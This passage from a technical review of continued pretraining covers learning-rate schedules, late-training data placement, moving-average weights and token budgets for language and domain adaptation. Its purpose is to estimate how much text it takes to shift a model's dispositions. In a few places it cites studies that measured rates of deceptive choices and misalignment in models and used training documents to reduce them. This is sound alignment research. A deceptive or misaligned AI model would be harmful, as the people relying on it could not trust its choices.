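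*Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) reports a harder test, in which a 570-million-parameter model was trained on 100 billion tokens each of English web text, program code and German, in that order. After training on code, the model had forgotten less English with every infinite schedule than with the cosine schedule, which rewarmed the learning rate to $3 \times 10^{-4}$. The model retained the most English with a constant rate of $1 \times 10^{-4}$, but it learned code slightly less well. With a constant rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, it learned code about as well as with the cosine schedule and still forgot less English.

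The paper concludes that infinite schedules should become the standard choice, but the gains are modest, and smaller when much of the training text is replay. After code training without replay, the average on English benchmarks was 40.1% for the lower constant rate and 38.6% for cosine. When half the text was replay, both scored 46.4%, and the higher constant rate scored 46.8%.

Outside researchers often can't use an infinite schedule, because developers tend to release models after the final drop in learning rate. An earlier checkpoint from an ordinary cosine run isn't a good substitute. Gupta and colleagues started from two earlier Pythia checkpoints and found no improvement on SlimPajama, but these checkpoints had also had less training, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from starting at a higher rate. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, DeepSeek took its own DeepSeek-V2 checkpoint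 from before the learning rate decayed and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens, with 30% replay, to improve its coding.

### A loss law for continued pretraining

Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, combine most of these effects in one formula. For a continued run that has reached step $t$, they write the loss as

$$L(t) = L_0 + A\,(S_1^{\text{pt}} + S_1^{\text{cpt}})^{-\alpha} - C_1 S_2^{\text{pt}} - C_2 S_2^{\text{cpt}} + B\left(1 - (1 + E\,S_1^{\text{cpt}})^{-\beta}\right).$$

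The label "pt" marks pretraining and "cpt" marks the continued run. $S_1$ is the summed learning rate from the worked example, and $S_2$ measures how much the rate has fallen. Each fall takes effect gradually over the following steps. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to observed losses, separately for old and new text.

- $L_0$ is the part of the loss that remains however long training lasts.
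- The term with $A$ shrinks as the summed rate grows, and stands for the general benefit of more training.
- The two terms with $C_1$ and $C_2$ subtract the improvement that comes from lowering the rate, first in pretraining and then in the continued run.
- The term with $B$ is the effect of changing the data. It starts at zero, grows quickly and then flattens. $B$ is positive for old text, where the loss rises, and negative for new text, where it falls.

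The formula uses the summed learning rate rather than a count of steps or tokens because Wang and colleagues found that runs with smaller sums moved less towards the new data. It fitted the losses closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.9944 on old text and 0.9993 on new text, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Constants fitted on some schedules also predicted the losses under others. This is more impressive than the close fit, which isn't surprising given that loss curves are smooth and the formula has eight constants. The formula also worked for Llama 3.2 1B, an open model from Meta, with public web text as a stand-in for its undisclosed training data.

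Wang and colleagues estimated $E$ at about 100 when they continued training from web text to Knowledge-Pile, another English collection. Applying the formula with that value to both billion-token runs in the worked example gives the run with five times the summed rate a data-change term only 1.8 to 2.8 times as large, for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The ratio is less than five because the effect of new data flattens as the sum grows. This is only an illustration, since $E$ came from one pair of datasets and a 106-million-parameter model, but it suggests that a fivefold difference in summed rate need not produce a fivefold difference in effect.

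Wang and colleagues switched to the new data at different points in pretraining, keeping the learning rate constant, and the data-change term followed nearly the same curve each time. The curve was also nearly the same for models with 106 million, 594 million and 1.7 billion parameters. At least for loss in small models, the effect of new text did not shrink in proportion to how much text the model had already been trained on. If dispositions behaved the same way, share of total training would be a poor measure of the dose of new text.

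However, the starting model's state does matter once its learning rate has fallen. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints for the same number of steps at the same learning rate. For SmolLM, a small open model, forgetting rose suddenly at the point in pretraining where its developers began lowering the rate. The paper attributes this to sharpness, meaning that the loss rises more steeply around the model's parameters after the decay, so a step of the same size does more damage. The summed learning rate of the continued run doesn't account for this difference. A model released at the end of its decay may be easier to disturb than its long training would suggest.

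### Learning rates in studies of dispositions

These experiments all measure loss or benchmark scores for knowledge and reasoning. A brief search found no study that varied the learning rate while measuring a disposition. Baines and colleagues vary the number of tokens and the model size in their main experiments, but not the learning rate. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about compassion, lists a single learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ with cosine decay. That study used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, so its learning rate isn't directly comparable with those for full training.

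Tice and colleagues measured misalignment repeatedly during midtraining and found that models typically reached their final rates of misalignment fairly early in the stage. This could be because the learning rate started high and later fell, or because the models had already learned most of what the documents could teach them. Telling these explanations apart would take runs at several learning rates.

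Developers currently choose learning rates for reasons other than shifting dispositions. *Thomson* (2026) used short pilot runs at each model size and set the peak to the rate with the lowest stable training loss. *Replay on Demand* (2026) trained its models on about 12 billion tokens with a peak of $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$, although an early pilot with smaller batches had favoured $1 \times 10^{-5}$. *FIRE* (2026) returns to the full original peak of $6 \times 10^{-4}$ for its second phase. These choices are reasonable for learning new text, but the rate that gives the lowest loss may not be the one that shifts a disposition with the fewest tokens.

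A direct test would train one base model on the same billion tokens at three or four peak learning rates, with a replay-only run at each. It would also need a longer run at the lowest rate, continued on fresh documents of the same kind until its learning rate, summed over all steps, matched that of a high-rate run. If those two runs showed similar shifts in disposition, researchers could roughly convert a token budget from one schedule to another. If not, a budget measured at one learning rate would be a poor guide to the one needed at another.

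## Data placed in the final phase of a falling learning rate

Developers often save their best text for the end of pretraining. As the learning rate falls towards zero, they switch from general web pages to a mix richer in mathematics, code and question-and-answer text, because they believe a token has more effect in this annealing phase than earlier. If so, a small set of documents about how an AI system behaves could shift a model far more at the end of a run than its share of all training suggests. The belief is only partly right, because although less training follows to overwrite late text, the low learning rate weakens its effect, and in the very last steps the low rate usually matters more.

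### Annealing mixes in open models

This phase takes up between 2% and 20% of total training in the published models that Liu and colleagues cite. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) reports that OLMo 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used its high-quality mix for the final 5.7% of training. Midtraining for its successor, Olmo 3 7B, used 100 billion tokens, excluding the long-text stage, or about 1.7% of the number used in pretraining.

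A recent open recipe used far more data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) gives the full schedule for Soofi S, a model with about 32 billion parameters. The last column below sums the learning rate over all steps of each stage, assuming that each decay follows one minus the square root of the fraction of the decay completed.

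| Stage | Tokens | Learning rate | Summed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 20 trillion | constant at $10^{-3}$ | about 795 |
| Annealing | 5 trillion | falls to $10^{-5}$ | about 68 |
| Extra annealing | 1.58 trillion | constant at $10^{-5}$ | about 0.6 |
| Final decay | 0.30 trillion | falls to zero | about 0.04 |

The final decay covered 300 billion tokens, but its summed learning rate was about the same as in the previous section's billion-token run, which started at $3 \times 10^{-4}$. Droste and colleagues saw no clear benchmark gain from this stage and discarded its checkpoints. This is only weak evidence about the effect of new text, because the stage reused the data mix from the previous two stages and the model may have had little left to learn from that mix.

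Lowering the learning rate improves a model by itself, so an improvement during annealing may not come from the annealing text. Bergsma and colleagues point to a 2024 experiment in which Parmar and colleagues continued training Nemotron-4 15B for 300 billion tokens. When they kept the original data mix and lowered the rate to zero, average accuracy rose from 48.9% to 51.5%. Better text raised it further, so only part of the total gain came from the text.

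### The final weights as a moving average

The AdamW optimizer offers a way to calculate how much each batch contributes to the finished model. Besides following the gradient, AdamW shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. With learning rate $\eta_t$ and weight-decay strength $\lambda$, one step is

$$\theta_t = (1 - \eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta_t u_t,$$

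where $u_t$ is the gradient from batch $t$ after AdamW has smoothed and rescaled it. Writing $x_t = -u_t/\lambda$ turns this into

$$\theta_t = (1 - \eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} + \eta_t\lambda\,x_t.$$

This is a moving average. Each step keeps almost all of the old value and mixes in a small fraction, $\eta_t\lambda$, of the new update. Every later step then shrinks that contribution a little. After $T$ steps, leaving aside what remains of the random starting values, the parameters are

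$$\theta_T = \sum_{i=1}^{T} c_i x_i, \qquad c_i = \eta_i\lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1 - \eta_j\lambda).$$

Bergsma and colleagues build on work by Wang and Aitchison, who noticed the moving average for a constant learning rate. The coefficient $c_i$ is large if the learning rate was high when the model trained on batch $i$ and little training followed.

Take a run of 500 billion tokens with 4-million-token batches, a constant rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and a weight decay of 0.1. Each step mixes in a fraction $3 \times 10^{-5}$. The last billion tokens take 250 steps, so their combined weight is

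$$1 - (1 - 3 \times 10^{-5})^{250} \approx 0.75\%.$$

They make up only 0.2% of the tokens, so they count for nearly four times the average. They count for about 42 times as much as the first billion tokens.

A falling learning rate reduces this advantage and can reverse it. In the next table, only the learning rate during the last 250 steps differs.

| Learning rate over the last billion tokens | Weight in the average |
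|---|---|
| Constant at $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.75% |
| Linear fall from $3 \times 10^{-4}$ to zero within these tokens | 0.37% |
| About $3 \times 10^{-5}$, as at the end of a standard cosine schedule | 0.075% |
| The end of a linear fall to zero over all 500 billion tokens | 0.00075% |

In the second row, the first 100 million of the billion tokens have about 0.07% of the weight in the average and the last 100 million have about 0.004%, although each has a token share of 0.02%. In the last row, the weight of the whole billion is less than 1/200 of its token share. The coefficients do not give text extra weight for being read at a low learning rate.

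As weight decay approaches zero, each step's coefficient becomes proportional to that step's learning rate, so a block of text has a weight proportional to the sum of the learning rates over the steps that train on it.

### Training re-evaluation curves

Early text loses influence on the finished model faster than its coefficients in the average imply. The update from an early batch was a good step for the model as it was then. By the end of training, the parameters may have moved so far that the same step no longer helps on that batch, or even raises the loss.

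Bergsma and colleagues measure what the model retains by taking the finished model back through its own training data. For each batch $\mathcal{B}_t$, in the original order, they record the loss under the final parameters:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{re}}(t) = \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{B}_t;\,\theta_T).$$

The training re-evaluation curve plots the final model's loss on each training batch, in the order the batches were seen. All the batches come from the same mixture, so the curve would be flat if the model had retained everything equally well. A dip means the model retained the text from that part of training better.

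The re-evaluation curve can differ sharply from ordinary training loss, which developers measure on each batch before the model learns from it. In one schedule, the learning rate drops to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The re-evaluation curve reaches its lowest point before the drop and then rises, while ordinary loss keeps falling after the drop. A developer who looked only at ordinary loss might therefore introduce valuable text too late.

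They predict the shape of the curve from the coefficients and the fraction of training completed, $\hat{t}$:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{re}}(\hat{t}) = 1 - c(\hat{t})^{0.5}\,\hat{t}^{\,m}.$$

The second factor reduces the influence of early text, and a larger exponent $m$ reduces it more. A rule for $m$ fitted to models with 111 million parameters predicted the shape of the curves, but not their depth, for models with up to 3.3 billion parameters. The correlations were about 0.98.

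The dip sometimes comes at the very end. *Straight to Zero* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, found that models fitted the last batches especially closely when the learning rate stayed constant or fell to a tenth of its peak. When the rate fell to zero, models had their lowest loss on batches slightly before the end. How far the rate falls therefore matters a great deal when placing text late in training.

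### Moving the same text to different points

A low re-evaluation loss shows where a model retained ordinary text. To test whether it also shows where in training to put special text, Bergsma and colleagues trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens each, including 5 billion from a code-rich mix that was 30% GitHub code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code-rich mix in a different tenth of training.

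Under every schedule, loss on held-out code-rich text was lowest for the model trained on code-rich text during the tenth of training where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. This tenth came before the cut when the learning rate was cut suddenly, and it was the last tenth when the rate fell linearly to zero, even though the curve rose at the very end. A block of 5 billion tokens is long enough to include both the dip and the subsequent rise, so the linear result supports placing data late but doesn't show that the final steps are useful.

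All 30 placements beat training without the code-rich mix, but only the best one for each schedule beat spreading the same text evenly through training. A developer who guesses the position wrong would have done better to spread the text evenly. The best position for code was also the worst for general text, because the code displaced general text at the point in training where the model would have retained it best.

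The second experiment more closely resembles the continued training runs in studies of dispositions. Bergsma and colleagues took a 3.9-billion-parameter model whose learning rate had reached zero at the end of 900 billion tokens of training, raised the rate again, and trained the model on 18 billion more tokens. They placed 1.3 billion tokens of a mathematics-rich mix either at the end of this run or near its middle, where the re-evaluation curve of an ordinary continued run had dipped. Placing the mix near the middle gave a lower loss on held-out mathematical text at all three peak learning rates they tried.

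The learning rate could plausibly explain this. The "halfway" block began at step 1,980 of 3,303, and with a linear fall, the learning rate summed over its steps was about ten times that of the final block. The effects were small, as expected from text that made up 0.14% of all training. Higher rates also had limited benefit, since at the highest of the three, even the model with middle placement had a worse mathematics loss than the original model.

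That highest rate produced the deepest dip in the re-evaluation curve, so the model fitted the inserted text most closely at the rate where it did worst on new text of the same kind. Bergsma and colleagues suspect memorisation. Their curves can help choose where to place data within one schedule, but they can't reliably show which schedule to choose. The same problem could arise with documents about honesty.

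Adding the mathematics-rich text about 97% of the way through the original pretraining run worked as well as the best continued run. A developer who still controls pretraining can therefore avoid both the extra 18 billion tokens and the search for a suitable new learning rate.

### Why annealing did nothing for Llama 3 405B

Meta tried annealing its Llama 3 models on the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. The version with 8 billion parameters improved strongly, while the 405-billion-parameter version did not. Bergsma and colleagues attribute the larger model's result to its learning-rate schedule. Its learning rate fell from $8 \times 10^{-7}$ to zero over the last 40 million tokens, which is about three steps with batches of 16 million tokens. The learning rates over those steps summed to around $10^{-6}$, more than 30,000 times smaller than the sum for the billion-token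 run in the previous section.

With so little movement, the model was unlikely to learn much from that text. However, a larger model may also have had less to gain from school-level problems, and Bergsma and colleagues did not retrain it with a longer annealing phase to find out. It is safest to treat the 405B result as poor evidence against the value of late data. A failed attempt to shift a disposition with a few steps at the end of a run would be equally uninformative.

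Their curves also fit some successful recipes. In a 2024 study by Feng and colleagues, a high-quality mix worked best when it filled the final 40% of training, which matches the predicted dip. The 5.7% phase of OLMo 2 13B falls within a narrower predicted dip. These matches support the curves, but less strongly than the placement experiments do, because the predictions came after the recipes.

### Separating late placement from a low rate

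In an ordinary training run, the text that comes late is also trained on at a low learning rate. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) separates timing from learning rate. Its main experiments start from a 630-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and continue training for 21 billion more, with a fixed budget of mathematical text. At the smallest budget, 2.1 billion tokens, the mathematical text could fill the last tenth of the continued run alone or make up 20% of the second half, with web text as the rest.

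When the learning rate fell throughout the continued run, mixing the mathematics in earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematical text. When the rate stayed constant, mixing it in later was better, and the best two-stage schedule put all the mathematics at the end with no replay. Late placement therefore helps on its own, but a falling rate can cancel the benefit. The same reversal between falling and constant rates appeared in a 3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the parameters process each token.

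Across 19 sets of runs, the best results came from keeping the learning rate high when mathematical text was added and lowering it only over the last 10% to 40% of the period containing that text. This worked better than keeping the rate constant or lowering it as soon as the mathematical text was added. The high rate lets the model learn more from the new text, and the short decay afterwards reduces the noise in its parameters.

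The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern on benchmarks. Raising the share of curated text in the last 10% of training gave the best score under a schedule that held the learning rate constant until that point. Under a cosine schedule, where the rate was already low by then, the same change gave a slightly worse score than keeping the data mix unchanged. The differences may partly be chance, but they agree with the controlled loss experiments.

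Developers can also increase the effect of late text by using smaller batches, which produce more steps from the same tokens. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, cut the batch size when high-quality text arrived, kept it low, and raised it again at the end. On a 15-billion-parameter model with 108 billion tokens of midtraining, average accuracy was 1.7 points higher than with a schedule that held the learning rate constant before lowering it, and 3 points higher than with cosine decay.

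The mathematical argument for late placement is harder to apply to dispositions. In that argument, high-quality text teaches the same lesson as the rest of the data but with less noise, so ending training on it leaves less noise in the model. Documents meant to make a model more honest teach a different lesson from much of the original text, and they aren't added for their low noise.

### Starting time and the share of new text

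Adding more of the new text does not necessarily make up for starting late. Liu and colleagues trained models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on 128 billion tokens, mostly web text, and varied when they introduced program code and what share of the mix it made up. They then fine-tuned every model on Python code and measured its loss on held-out Python.

Starting early with 80% code gave the best result. When the code started only after 105 billion tokens, 80% was substantially worse than 10%. Results also got worse as the mix went from 10% code starting at 42 billion tokens, to 20% starting at 63 billion, to 30% starting at 84 billion. If the code continued to the end of the run, those three mixes contained roughly 9, 13 and 13 billion tokens of code, so the two later starts did worse than the first despite including more code.

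Liu and colleagues interpret this as a loss of plasticity, meaning that the model becomes less able to adapt as pretraining proceeds. But their cosine schedule had already lowered the learning rate to about a tenth of its peak by 105 billion tokens, and it then fell to almost zero. Starting late therefore also meant smaller updates, so the experiment can't separate lost plasticity from the effect of a low learning rate. However, smaller updates alone don't easily explain why 80% code did worse than 10%, since they should weaken the benefit of extra code without making it harmful. An abrupt change of data shortly before fine-tuning may also have contributed.

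The comparison with pure code supports that reading. The 160-million-parameter model reached a Python loss of 2.13 when code made up 20% of its data from 12.6 billion tokens onwards, 2.22 when it switched entirely to code at 83 billion tokens, and 2.31 with no code. The 20% mix included about 23 billion tokens of code, and the full switch about 45 billion. The model trained on the mix also had a lower loss on web text after fine-tuning, at 5.08 compared with 5.37.

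These gains depended on how different the new text was from the old. In the largest model (1 billion parameters), code lowered the Python loss by 0.29, whereas instruction data and better web text barely changed it. Liu and colleagues could predict much of this by comparing how often each token appeared in the old and new text. This comparison would hardly distinguish stories about honest AI systems from stories about deceptive ones, so it is little use for predicting a shift in disposition.

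### The weight of a small continued run

The moving average gives a more useful denominator for a continued run than the total number of tokens. The run's combined weight is approximately

$$1 - e^{-\lambda \sum \eta},$$

where the sum covers only the continued run. The length of the original training drops out. With a weight decay of 0.1, a billion tokens read in 250 steps while the rate falls from $3 \times 10^{-4}$ to zero carry 0.37% of the average, whether the base model had trained on 500 billion tokens or 15 trillion. For the 15-trillion-token model in the opening example, that is about 56 times the run's share of all training.

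This still falls far short of explaining the large shifts reported in some experiments. If half the run is replay, the new documents make up about 0.19% of the average. With that figure in place of the token share, the proportional formula gives a drop in the rate of deceptive choices from 40% to 39.93%, whereas Tice and colleagues report a drop from 45% to 9%.

However, the moving average describes parameters, and a model's behaviour need not change in proportion to them. Updates from trillions of tokens about cooking, football and tax law may have effects on deception that largely cancel out, while updates from documents that all describe honest AI systems may keep shifting behaviour in the same direction. In that case, a weight of 0.19% could be enough to change the model's behaviour, provided it is trained on the documents before the learning rate has fallen too far.

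## Token budgets for adapting a model to a new language

Language adaptation is a useful test of whether a small share of training can have a large effect when every new document pushes the model towards the same language. For some models, the amount of earlier text in that language is roughly known. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, of which less than 0.005%, or under 100 million tokens, was Basque. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, continued its pretraining with about 8.4 billion tokens of Basque. This was only 0.4% of the model's total training, but more than 80 times as much Basque as it had seen before. It would be much harder to count the earlier tokens relevant to honesty, because no program can identify that text as easily as it can identify Basque.

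### Budgets in recent projects

Early projects such as Chinese LLaMA (2023) and the Japanese model Swallow (2024) added tokens for the new language to the model's vocabulary and then continued its pretraining. Recent projects start from models that already have some ability in many languages, and some keep the original vocabulary. *From Zero to Hero* (Arakelyan, Avetisyan et al., 2026) adapted Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model from Google, to Armenian and also tested HyGPT-10b, another group's Armenian version of Gemma 2 9B. *Optimizing LLMs for Italian* (Moroni, Puccetti et al., 2025) adapted Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

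| Base model and language | Original tokens | Target tokens | Share of all training | Passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 2 trillion | 8.4 billion | 0.42% | about 2 | 27.4 to 34.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 2 trillion | 8.4 billion | 0.42% | about 2 | 26.7 to 30.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 2 trillion | 8.4 billion | 0.42% | about 2 | 32.5 to 34.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 8 trillion | 8.4 billion | 0.10% | about 2 | 42.2 to 49.4 |
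| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 15 trillion | 8.4 billion | 0.06% | about 2 | 42.3 to 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Italian | 15 trillion | 9.4 billion | 0.06% | not stated | 66.4 to 66.6 |
| Mistral 7B, Italian | undisclosed | 9.4 billion | unknown | not stated | 65.4 to 67.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Armenian | not stated | 7.3 billion | unknown | about 2 (news) | 47.7 to 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Armenian (HyGPT) | 8 trillion | about 10 billion | 0.12% | undisclosed | 48 to 44 |

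The developers reported the original totals. Most of the target-token figures are steps multiplied by batch size, minus English text and code. Each language has its own tests, so scores are comparable only within a language.

The Basque rows are evidence against measuring dose as a share of all training. Llama 3.1 was further trained on the same number of Basque tokens as Llama 2, and they made up about a seventh as large a share of its training, yet its score rose twice as much. Llama 3.1 was already much better at Basque, which may have made the new text more useful. But a high starting score can also leave little room to improve, as with Llama 3.1 in Italian. Tikhomirov and Chernyshev (2024), in *Facilitating Large Language Model Russian Adaptation with Learned Embedding Propagation*, argued that language-specific models were losing their advantage as open models became more multilingual.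 That fits the Italian results better than the Basque ones.

### Writing, reading and local knowledge

None of these projects measured fluent writing, reading and local knowledge separately over a single training run, so the token budget for each has to be estimated by combining results from different languages.

A model's predictions of the new language improve early and smoothly. In the Armenian project, a smaller Gemma 4 model's loss per byte of Armenian text fell by 14% after training on 2 billion tokens. Llama 2's perplexity on Basque (roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token) fell from 23.6 to 3.4 over the full run. Neither measure shows when a native speaker would call the writing fluent. Writing also tends to lag behind understanding. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna et al., 2026) reports that base models can often interpret poorly supported languages that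 they can't reliably write, and that continued pretraining let its Llama 3 models write coherently in more languages.

Moroni and colleagues give scores at two points in their Italian runs for Mistral 7B with its original vocabulary. A quarter of the tokens were English.

| Test | Before | After 1.3 billion tokens | After 12.6 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Italian | 86.6 | 87.4 | 88.1 |
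| Translation from Italian | 87.8 | 87.9 | 88.0 |
| Commonsense sentence completion | 56.5 | 58.3 | 60.5 |
| Exam-style knowledge | 47.4 | 49.3 | 46.6 |
| Questions about a passage | 68.9 | 67.4 | 66.9 |

Translation into Italian made about half its gain in the first tenth of the run. Translation from Italian, which depends more on understanding, barely changed. Scores on exam-style knowledge questions rose, then fell to slightly below where they started, and the model got steadily worse at answering questions about a passage. Stopping at 1.3 billion tokens would therefore have produced a better model for some purposes.

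Llama 2's accuracy on Basque tests changed much more abruptly. It jumped by 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 (roughly 1.7 to 3.4 billion Basque tokens), even though perplexity fell smoothly. The tests mix reading, language proficiency and local trivia, so the jump doesn't show which of them improved. It may also reflect the tests more than the model, since accuracy can hide gradual improvement.

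The jump also depended on the English in the training mix. Without that 20%, the model trained on a quarter more Basque and reached a similar perplexity, but its test score rose by only 1.5 points. Elhady and colleagues trace this to the first few steps, when the model lost almost all of its ability to infer a task from examples, such as picking the largest of three numbers. By step 1,000 it had moved 15 times as far from its original parameters as the model also trained on English, although both followed the same learning-rate schedule. Including English in only the first tenth of the run prevented most of the damage.

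Arakelyan and colleagues found something similar in Armenian. Each of their main runs used 10 billion tokens, including 20% English replay and 5% code. With news as the only Armenian text and a peak learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the model became slightly better at Armenian grammar, but its score on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, fell from 61.9% to 40.7%. With the same text and number of tokens but a peak of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, the score fell only to 55.0%. Switching 6% of the training mix from news to mathematics and science problems, two thirds of them translated into Armenian, then raised the score to 71.6%.

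Some of the fall they describe as a loss of knowledge may instead be a loss of skill at multiple-choice questions, as in Basque, because each Belebele question comes with the passage needed to answer it. The science problems could have restored that skill as well as adding knowledge, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The evidence for gains in local knowledge is weaker. On INCLUDE, a test with questions about Armenia, training on news at the lower learning rate raised the score from 41.6% to 43.6%, and adding the science problems raised it to 45.6%. Each score comes from a single run and has a margin of error of about 4 points, so even 7 billion Armenian tokens have not produced a clear gain.

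### Tokens per word

An Armenian word averages 4.15 tokens with Gemma 4's tokenizer and 12.2 with Llama 3.1's. Each Armenian letter takes two bytes, and a Llama 3.1 token covers only 1.16 bytes of Armenian text on average, so a token usually covers less than one letter. The Armenian news corpus has 789 million words, which is 3.3 billion tokens for Gemma 4 and would be about 9.6 billion for Llama 3.1. With a tokenizer built for Armenian, which needs 1.48 tokens per word, the corpus is 1.15 billion tokens.

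The same documents could therefore count as 1 billion tokens or nearly 10 billion. This affects comparisons with English token budgets. At 1.3 tokens per English word, the main run's 7.3 billion Armenian tokens contain about as many words as 2.3 billion English tokens.

Adding vocabulary for the new language reduces the number of tokens needed to encode a text, but the model has to learn what the new tokens mean. Arakelyan and colleagues tested this on a small model, Gemma-4-E2B, with 2 billion tokens per run. They measured loss in bits per byte, which allows a fair comparison between tokenizers.

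| Model | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 0.448 |
| Adapted, original vocabulary | 0.387 |
| Adapted, 8,000 added tokens | 0.628 |
| Adapted, 16,000 added tokens | 0.651 |

With added vocabulary, the model performed 40% to 45% worse than the unadapted model. Each new token's embedding starts as an average of the embeddings of the old tokens it replaces. The model had already learned to combine the old tokens well, and 2 billion tokens of training were too few for it to learn to use the new ones.

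The performance lost by changing the vocabulary varies a lot, though. Moroni and colleagues replaced Mistral's tokenizer with an Italian one that shared about half its entries with the original, and the model regained its earlier performance on Italian tests after about 2 billion tokens. With the same averaging method, it finished the run at 66.9, compared with 67.6 for the original vocabulary. The new tokenizer used about a quarter fewer tokens for the same Italian text, so its users would trade a little accuracy for less computation. The Armenian models might also have recovered in a longer run.

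In *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*, Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) found that with the usual way of extending a vocabulary, up to about 10% of added tokens were unreachable, meaning the tokenizer never produces them. A tokenizer builds words by merging pieces in a fixed order, so if it already builds "information" from "inform" and "ation", adding "infor" and "mation" changes nothing. They also cite earlier findings that larger vocabulary extensions need longer training.

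### Repeated passes over scarce text

For many languages, the supply of text limits the token budget. Arakelyan and colleagues trained small models from scratch on their news corpus for one, four and eight passes. For a model with 410 million parameters, loss on a range of Armenian texts fell from 0.649 to 0.559 and then 0.526 bits per byte. Going from four to eight passes still helped, but less than going from one to four.

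Adding new text helped more than repeating the news for the same amount of training. A mix of the news and a second Armenian corpus, trained on for as long as four passes over the news alone, gave a loss of 0.532. That nearly matches eight passes over the news, with half the training. The comparison slightly favors the mix because the second corpus and some of the test texts came from the wider web.

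These models were trained from scratch, and an already pretrained model might respond differently to repetition. The best evidence from continued pretraining comes from the adapted Gemma model, which trained on each science problem seven to nine times. When the same number of tokens came from a larger pool, so that the model saw each problem only once or twice, its average score was 49.4 instead of 50.0, a difference within the margin of error. However, the larger pool contained proportionally less mathematics, and the model trained on it did better on mathematics exams and worse on history. Repetition seems to do little harm at this scale, at least when most of the training text is other material.

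### Defaults and values

A model that can write Armenian may still answer an Armenian question in English. How often it does so is a tendency rather than a skill, and most of the tests above don't measure it because they fix the language of the answer. Tikhomirov and Chernyshev describe a related tendency in Russian adaptation, where a model given new vocabulary tokens keeps spelling words out with the old ones until further training changes this.

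The Armenian project shows a clearer change in a default. On a test of around 50 questions that requires answers in a strict format, the base model scored 4%, the model trained on news at the lower learning rate scored 36%, and the model also trained on science problems scored 92%. The problems made up about 600 million tokens of the run, repeated from 83 million distinct tokens. They came with answers, so this is a budget for learning a format by example. It is far below the billions of tokens used to train the model on Armenian.

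Most of these projects didn't test the models' values. A brief search, which didn't cover politeness or political opinions, found only one study that measured values before and after further training on text in particular languages. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) used mT5, an older multilingual model that learns by filling in gaps in text. They trained its smallest version further on 2,000 or 10,000 sentences from encyclopedia articles, news, the Bible or the Quran. Before and after this training, the model completed 237 statements based on the World Values Survey in each of 13 languages, for example by choosing whether doing interesting work is "important" or "unimportant".

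After training on only 2,000 sentences, between 7% and 43% of the answers had changed, depending on the text and the languages. This is weak evidence of new values, because an answer counts as changed whenever the more likely option switches, and a nearly undecided model can switch after a very small update. The model's original answers barely correlated with those of people in the survey, and versions of different sizes gave different answers to about a fifth of the questions. Among the news sources, the politically neutral Reuters tended to change the most answers. Only 14% of the changes were specific to one training language, which suggests that most came from further training in general.

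El Mekki, Atou and colleagues (2025) set out to change a model's values deliberately in *NileChat*. They continued pretraining Qwen-2.5-3B for one pass over 98.57 billion words, most of them chosen for other purposes. The data included about 2.25 million stories, essays, reviews and conversations in Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, which a larger model wrote in the voices of people described in the World Values Survey. They report that the finished model outperformed similar-sized Arabic models on tests that included alignment with local values. But this model had also been instruction-tuned, and comparing finished models can't show how much of the difference came from the 2.25 million generated texts.

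The billions of tokens spent on language adaptation are therefore a poor guide to how many it takes to change a value. Much of that text was needed for the model to learn words, grammar and local facts, which a base model doesn't need to learn from English documents about honesty. Deliberately changing values can have side effects, however. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that adapting models to cultural values can make their factual knowledge worse.

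## Token budgets and scaling laws for code, mathematics and specialist domains

A base model usually knows something about code, mathematics or finance already, because its pretraining text included some. Training it further in one of these fields is therefore closer than teaching it a new language to shifting a disposition such as honesty, which the model has also read about. Some projects in these fields measured the model at several token counts, and researchers have fitted formulas to the results.

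### Budgets since 2023

The best-known early runs used hundreds of billions of tokens. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and Meta trained it on 500 billion more, mostly code, to make Code Llama (2023). The share of problems the 7-billion-parameter version solved on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, rose from about an eighth to about a third. Llemma (2023) trained that version on another 200 billion tokens rich in mathematics, which raised its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from about 5% to 18%. DeepSeekMath (2024) added 500 billion tokens to the training of a code model already trained on about 4 trillion, and reached 36% on the same test.

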